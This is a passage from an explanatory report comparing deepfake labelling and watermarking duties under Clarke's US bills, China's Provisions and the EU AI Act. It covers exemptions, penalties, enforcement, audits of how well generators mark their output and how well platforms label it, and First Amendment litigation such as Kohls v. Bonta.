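The EU is most lenient about minor editing. Providers need not mark standard edits or changes that do not substantially alter the material. The Commission's examples include removing red-eye, blurring faces and turning a black-and-white film into colour. Replacing a face does require a mark. Clarke's bills likewise waive the notices for recordings of real people that have not been substantially modified by digital means. In China, a colourised photograph would probably need no conspicuous label. But Article 16 also covers edited content, so an online service that colourises the photograph with a generative model must still add the implicit label.

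The EU duties on marking and deepfake labels do not apply where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. This exemption can cover public authorities other than the police, but it does not exempt governments in general. For example, a government weather service that posts an AI-written storm warning without human review has to label it. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

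Clarke's version is broader in one respect, because it waives the notices for anything that federal employees, or people acting under federal authority, produce to further public safety or national security, even if no separate law authorises the fake. City and state police acting on their own authority would not qualify. Federal agents would still need to watermark a fake video unless the Attorney General exempted that class of record, which could be a problem in an undercover operation. The Chinese Provisions do not expressly exempt the police or the government, but higher-ranking laws take precedence over them. They also apply only to internet information services, so they probably don't cover an agency's internal tool.

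### A six-minute satirical video

Suppose two comedians who earn their living from an online comedy channel take six minutes of genuine footage of a transport minister at a press conference. Without the minister's consent, they use an online AI service to replace the sound with a clone of the minister's voice calmly making an absurd announcement about trains. They then post the result on a video platform that had no part in making it.

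The table shows who adds what if the whole process takes place under one law. The entries for Clarke's bill assume that a reasonable person would believe the clip, those for China that its metadata survives until upload, and those for the EU that it is a deep fake but evidently satirical.

| Who | Clarke's 2021 bill | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service | Adds nothing itself, but must offer a way to add the watermark and notices | Metadata in the file; an explicit label at the start of the video and around it | Machine-readable marks in the file: signed metadata and a watermark if it follows the Code |
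| Comedians | A watermark in the file; at least one spoken statement; a written statement at the bottom for all six minutes | A declaration on upload, using the platform's labelling function | An "AI" label that viewers see by the start, for example beside the player |
| Video platform | Nothing | A notice beside the video that it is synthetic; its own details in the metadata | Nothing |

Under Clarke's bill, the comedians need no label if a reasonable viewer would realize the video is fake. Otherwise, they need all three labels, and the 2023 version adds an icon or link. If they also released the soundtrack as a podcast, it would need at least three spoken statements: one at the start, one between the second and fourth minutes, and one in the last two minutes.

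A video can be evidently satirical and still falsely appear authentic, because viewers can understand that a film mocks the minister but think that the voice is real, perhaps cut together from old speeches. The EU label could follow an example from the law firm Philip Lee, which puts the text "voices generated with" before the basic icon. This wording suits a video whose pictures are genuine. If the satire were not evident, signatories of the Code would have to put the label on the picture, and repeat it where possible. In the Commission's view, the comedians would not have to add a label at all if they were hobbyists.

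In China, the service must verify the comedians' identities and prompt them to get the minister's consent, which a label does not replace. Article 6 also prohibits using deep synthesis to harm the nation's image, so mocking a minister could be risky even if they label the video well. If they asked for a copy without the explicit label, the service could supply one but would have to log it. If their editing software then removed the metadata but they declared the video as synthetic, the platform would label it "possibly synthetic" instead of "synthetic". If they didn't declare it, the platform would label it as suspected synthetic content only if it detected traces of AI.

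## Penalties, enforcement and the objections to labelling

Clarke's bills would have allowed prison sentences for leaving the label off a deepfake, but only for people with certain malicious purposes. The EU AI Act relies on fines, and the Chinese Provisions leave penalties to other laws. The United States has no general federal labelling duty, so federal prosecutors instead use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual deepfakes.

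### Clarke's bills: punishing the missing label

Under Clarke's 2021 bill, anyone who knowingly left the labels off a false personation record, or removed them in order to pass it on, could have gone to prison for up to five years in any of these situations:

- They wanted to humiliate or harass the person shown, and the record contained sexual images.
- They wanted to cause violence or an armed or diplomatic conflict, or to interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the record posed a credible threat of doing so.
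- They were committing a related crime, such as fraud or identity theft.
- They were a foreign power or its agent and wanted, for example, to influence a policy debate or an election.

The bill also allowed civil penalties of up to $150,000 per record, even without a malicious purpose. The comedians who made the joke clip of the transport minister could have owed up to that much if a reasonable viewer would have believed it.

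The person in the clip could sue as well. Damages were the victim's actual losses plus the maker's profits, or a fixed sum if that was higher. The fixed sum was $50,000 if the victim suffered noticeable harm or ran a tangible risk of it, $100,000 if the clip also showed extreme or outrageous conduct, and $150,000 for explicit sexual content intended to humiliate. Victims could ask the court to seal the case to avoid publicising the fake. But they could sue only over missing or altered labels, so a victim of a properly labelled fake would have had to rely on other laws, such as defamation law, which the bill left in place.

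Many makers of deepfakes are anonymous or live abroad, so the bill allowed an "in rem" action, a lawsuit against a thing, which courts have long used for property such as ships. A victim who had searched for the maker without success, or who could not bring the maker before an American court, could sue the deepfake itself. The court could then declare that the deepfake was probably false and lacked the required labels. It could also order the maker to give up any profits, although a maker who could not be found would be unlikely to pay. The bill did not let the court order platforms to remove the deepfake in such a case, so the victim would mainly have gained an official document to show to an employer or a newspaper. The bill waived the filing fee for people who certified that they mainly wanted to restore their reputation.

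The Justice Department would have been the main enforcer, with coordinators in every federal prosecutor's office for sexual deepfakes and deepfakes from foreign states. The bill set no penalty for software makers who ignored their own duties. It was also carelessly drafted in places. One clause extended the law on identity fraud to deepfakes but joined its five conditions with "and", where the drafters presumably meant "or". Read literally, the clause covered a forged video only if it met all five, which included being obscene, containing fighting words and calling for imminent lawless action.

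### What the United States enforces instead

Daily Citizen's *Feds Convict First Person for Crimes Under 'Take It Down' Act* lists the maximum prison terms under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Each time someone shares an intimate image of an adult, real or fake, without consent, they face up to two years. Each threat to do so carries up to 18 months, and sharing such an image of a minor carries up to three years.

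The first person convicted under the Act was probably James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. The Justice Department said that he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, and had harassed his victims with calls, voicemails, texts and online posts. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which probably account for most of those years, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for a deepfake alone.

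Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 the government seized CFAKE.com and other domains that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Justice Department cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act when it announced the seizures. Seizing a domain works even if the site's operators are anonymous or abroad, which is the problem Clarke's action against the record was meant to solve. It is also the stronger remedy because it takes the material offline, at least at that address.

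The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces platforms' duty to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act treats failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice, a legal category that also covers misleading advertising. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, around the time the duty began. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if a platform misses the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

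### China: other laws, a register and suspension

Article 22 of the Chinese central government's Provisions requires authorities to punish violations under the "relevant laws and administrative regulations", and more heavily if the consequences were serious. It sets no fines itself. The police can impose sanctions for breaches of public security, and prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct is a crime.

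The relevant laws include those the Provisions are based on, such as the statutes on cybersecurity and personal information, and which one applies depends on the violation. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. An app that let people swap faces without regard for consent might risk such a fine, but one that only failed to label an invented landscape would not, because no personal data is involved.

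The regulators can also enforce the rules without fines. Under Article 19, providers must file with the authorities if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a vague phrase that roughly means the service can influence public opinion or help people organise. They must also display the filing number on their website or app. Companies that supply the technology must file as well. App stores have to check these filings and act against apps that break the rules, if necessary by removing them. A company that fails to file can therefore lose its place in app stores before any regulator has checked its labels.

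If the authorities find a significant security risk, Article 21 lets them require a provider to suspend new content, user registration or other services until it has fixed the problem. For a fast-growing app, a month without new users could easily cost more than a fine.

Companies carry out much of the enforcement against individuals. Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, keep records, report illegal content, and act against the users responsible, with measures ranging from warnings to closing accounts. A user who removes a label is probably much more likely to lose an account than to be taken to court.

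### The EU: large fines and difficult checks

The maximum fine for breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*). The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

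National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. If an advertising agency used ChatGPT to make a deep fake and published it without a label, a national authority would deal with the agency, and the AI Office could examine whether OpenAI had marked the file.

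Authorities could not act against older generators for missing machine-readable marks until the extension ended on 2 December 2026, so this part of the law has hardly had time to work. Compliance may also be hard to check. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 requires providers to mark content but does not require a shared test of the marks, an independent audit, or a way to detect the marks without tools the providers control. An authority checking a company's watermark may therefore have to rely on that company's own detector. In Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes* (2026), experts also warned that common standards are missing.

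Another difficulty is enforcing the Act abroad. It binds foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, but a small app developer in Pakistan or Vietnam is much harder to fine than one in France. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked up where the providers of 40 popular image generators were based, and only three of the generators came from a company in an EU country.

### "Malicious makers will not label"

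People who make a deepfake to swindle or smear someone have no reason to label it as fake. One objection to labelling laws is therefore that they burden honest makers without affecting the dangerous ones.

Deceivers can simply leave off a label, so China and the EU require the generator to mark the file, which means deceivers have to remove the mark. Platforms can then detect the mark and add a label, whatever the uploader intended. This works only if most generators mark their output and most platforms look for the marks. Several audits have tested one or the other of these conditions.

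Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU duties applied. They asked each for a harmless picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the deepfake of Trump, they asked for one of a flood in Maastricht. They then checked the files and the systems' documentation for marks. Only 19 of the 50 (38%) used a machine-readable mark, and 12 of those relied wholly or partly on metadata, which is easy to remove. Four systems (8%) always put a visible label on the deepfake, and another five did so only in the free version or if the user chose it.

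The large companies did much better than the rest. Eight of the ten systems that ran on their provider's own model marked their images, compared with two of the ten on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the Hugging Face systems used models whose developers added watermarks in their own products, but the watermarks did not carry over. People who wanted an unmarked fake could therefore get one by using a different website, without any technical skill. More generators may mark their output now that the law requires it, but anyone can still run an open model at home and leave the marks out.

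Labelling by platforms has improved more clearly. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no label on 58% of AI-generated content on TikTok in a first round and 41% in a second. The auditors found only one label that the platform itself had added, so labelling depended almost entirely on creators' honesty.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, run on 21 September 2026. The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to four platforms without declaring them as synthetic. Fifteen of the files contained detectable marks. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The table compares this with an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which used different files, so the comparison shows the trend only roughly.

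| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's earlier test | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

TikTok and YouTube did not label the files from OpenAI's tools, even though they carried metadata, content credentials and a watermark. Platforms also stripped most of the marks from the files they published, which would leave less for the next platform to detect. The watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read generally survived, which supports the EU Code's requirement for more than one layer of marking.

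The test uploads were files that nobody had tampered with, so for a more realistic picture Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts in late August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Among 400 posts found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Labels were much more common on posts found with terms such as "madewithai", whose creators were often open about using AI. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

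These numbers do not show that 29 people or platforms broke the law. The sample is small, some of the creators may count as private individuals, and the Digital Services Act suggests labelling to large platforms without strictly requiring it. The researchers also counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the best fakes. Five posts that they could not identify as synthetic had a platform label, which suggests that labels can reveal fakes that trained people miss.

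The objection is therefore largely right about determined deceivers, who can choose an unmarked generator or remove the marks. It is weaker for everyone else, including people who make a misleading clip in a popular app and don't think about its metadata. But some of the user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. If platforms label most harmless fakes and miss most harmful ones, the harmful ones may become more convincing.

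Clarke's answer was to make the missing label itself punishable. This probably adds less than it seems to, because fraud and identity theft are already crimes. Its main use would have been against fakes that no other law clearly covered.

### "Compelled labels burden speech"

In the United States, labelling laws also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to require speech as well as to forbid it. The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, denounced it and on 17 September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln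 Law Institute, which represents him.

The first law, AB 2839, banned deceptive AI-generated content about candidates in the months around an election. Satire was legal only with a disclaimer, which Kohls's lawyers said was too large to fit on his videos. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law in October 2024. He found in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that it did not use the least restrictive means of protecting elections, as the strict test for most laws that target speech for its content requires.

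In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) issued a final ruling against AB 2839 the following August. He accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections but wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he thought the state should have relied on fact-checking and counter-speech, and he found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it. He also rejected the argument that a compelled disclaimer is a mild requirement, because it would "kill the joke".

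Mendez struck down the second California law, AB 2655, for a different reason. The law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and to respond to users' reports within 36 hours. He ruled against it on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) reports that he found it conflicted with section 230, the federal liability shield for websites. This reasoning would not put a federal labelling law at risk, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes.

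California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, does not appear to have ruled yet. In its brief, X Corp. defends only the ruling on AB 2655, and it is unclear whether the state is also contesting the one on AB 2839. *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* (Hansen) reports that another federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law on election deepfakes. Neither judge's decision binds other courts. Both decisions concern political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, so a rule about labelling fake product endorsements might well survive.

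Clarke's 2021 bill avoids some of the problems that Mendez found. It would have let Kohls publish his parody without a disclaimer if no reasonable person would mistake it for the real Harris, and its script makes such a mistake seem unlikely. Makers could replace the prescribed notices with their own if a reasonable person would find these more prominent. Only the person in the fake, or an organisation connected with that person, could sue for damages. Mendez had objected that AB 2839 let people sue who could not have suffered any injury.

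The bill also let makers ask the Attorney General whether a planned video would be legal. The answer was due within 30 days, and the government could not take action against anyone who relied on it in good faith. Makers could also petition to waive the labels for a whole category of content if labelling would impede speech that the First Amendment protects. These safeguards would have helped a film studio more than a satirist, because 30 days is a long time in an election campaign. Someone who wanted to mock the president with a believable, unlabelled fake would also have had to ask permission from the Attorney General, whom the president appoints and who sits in the cabinet.

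The bill's definition of harm would probably have been its weakest point in court, because it includes embarrassment and changes to a policy debate, and most good political satire tries to cause both. Satire that fools people at first, as many good hoaxes do, would have needed a notice at the bottom of the picture from the first frame, so Mendez's objection about killing the joke would fully apply.
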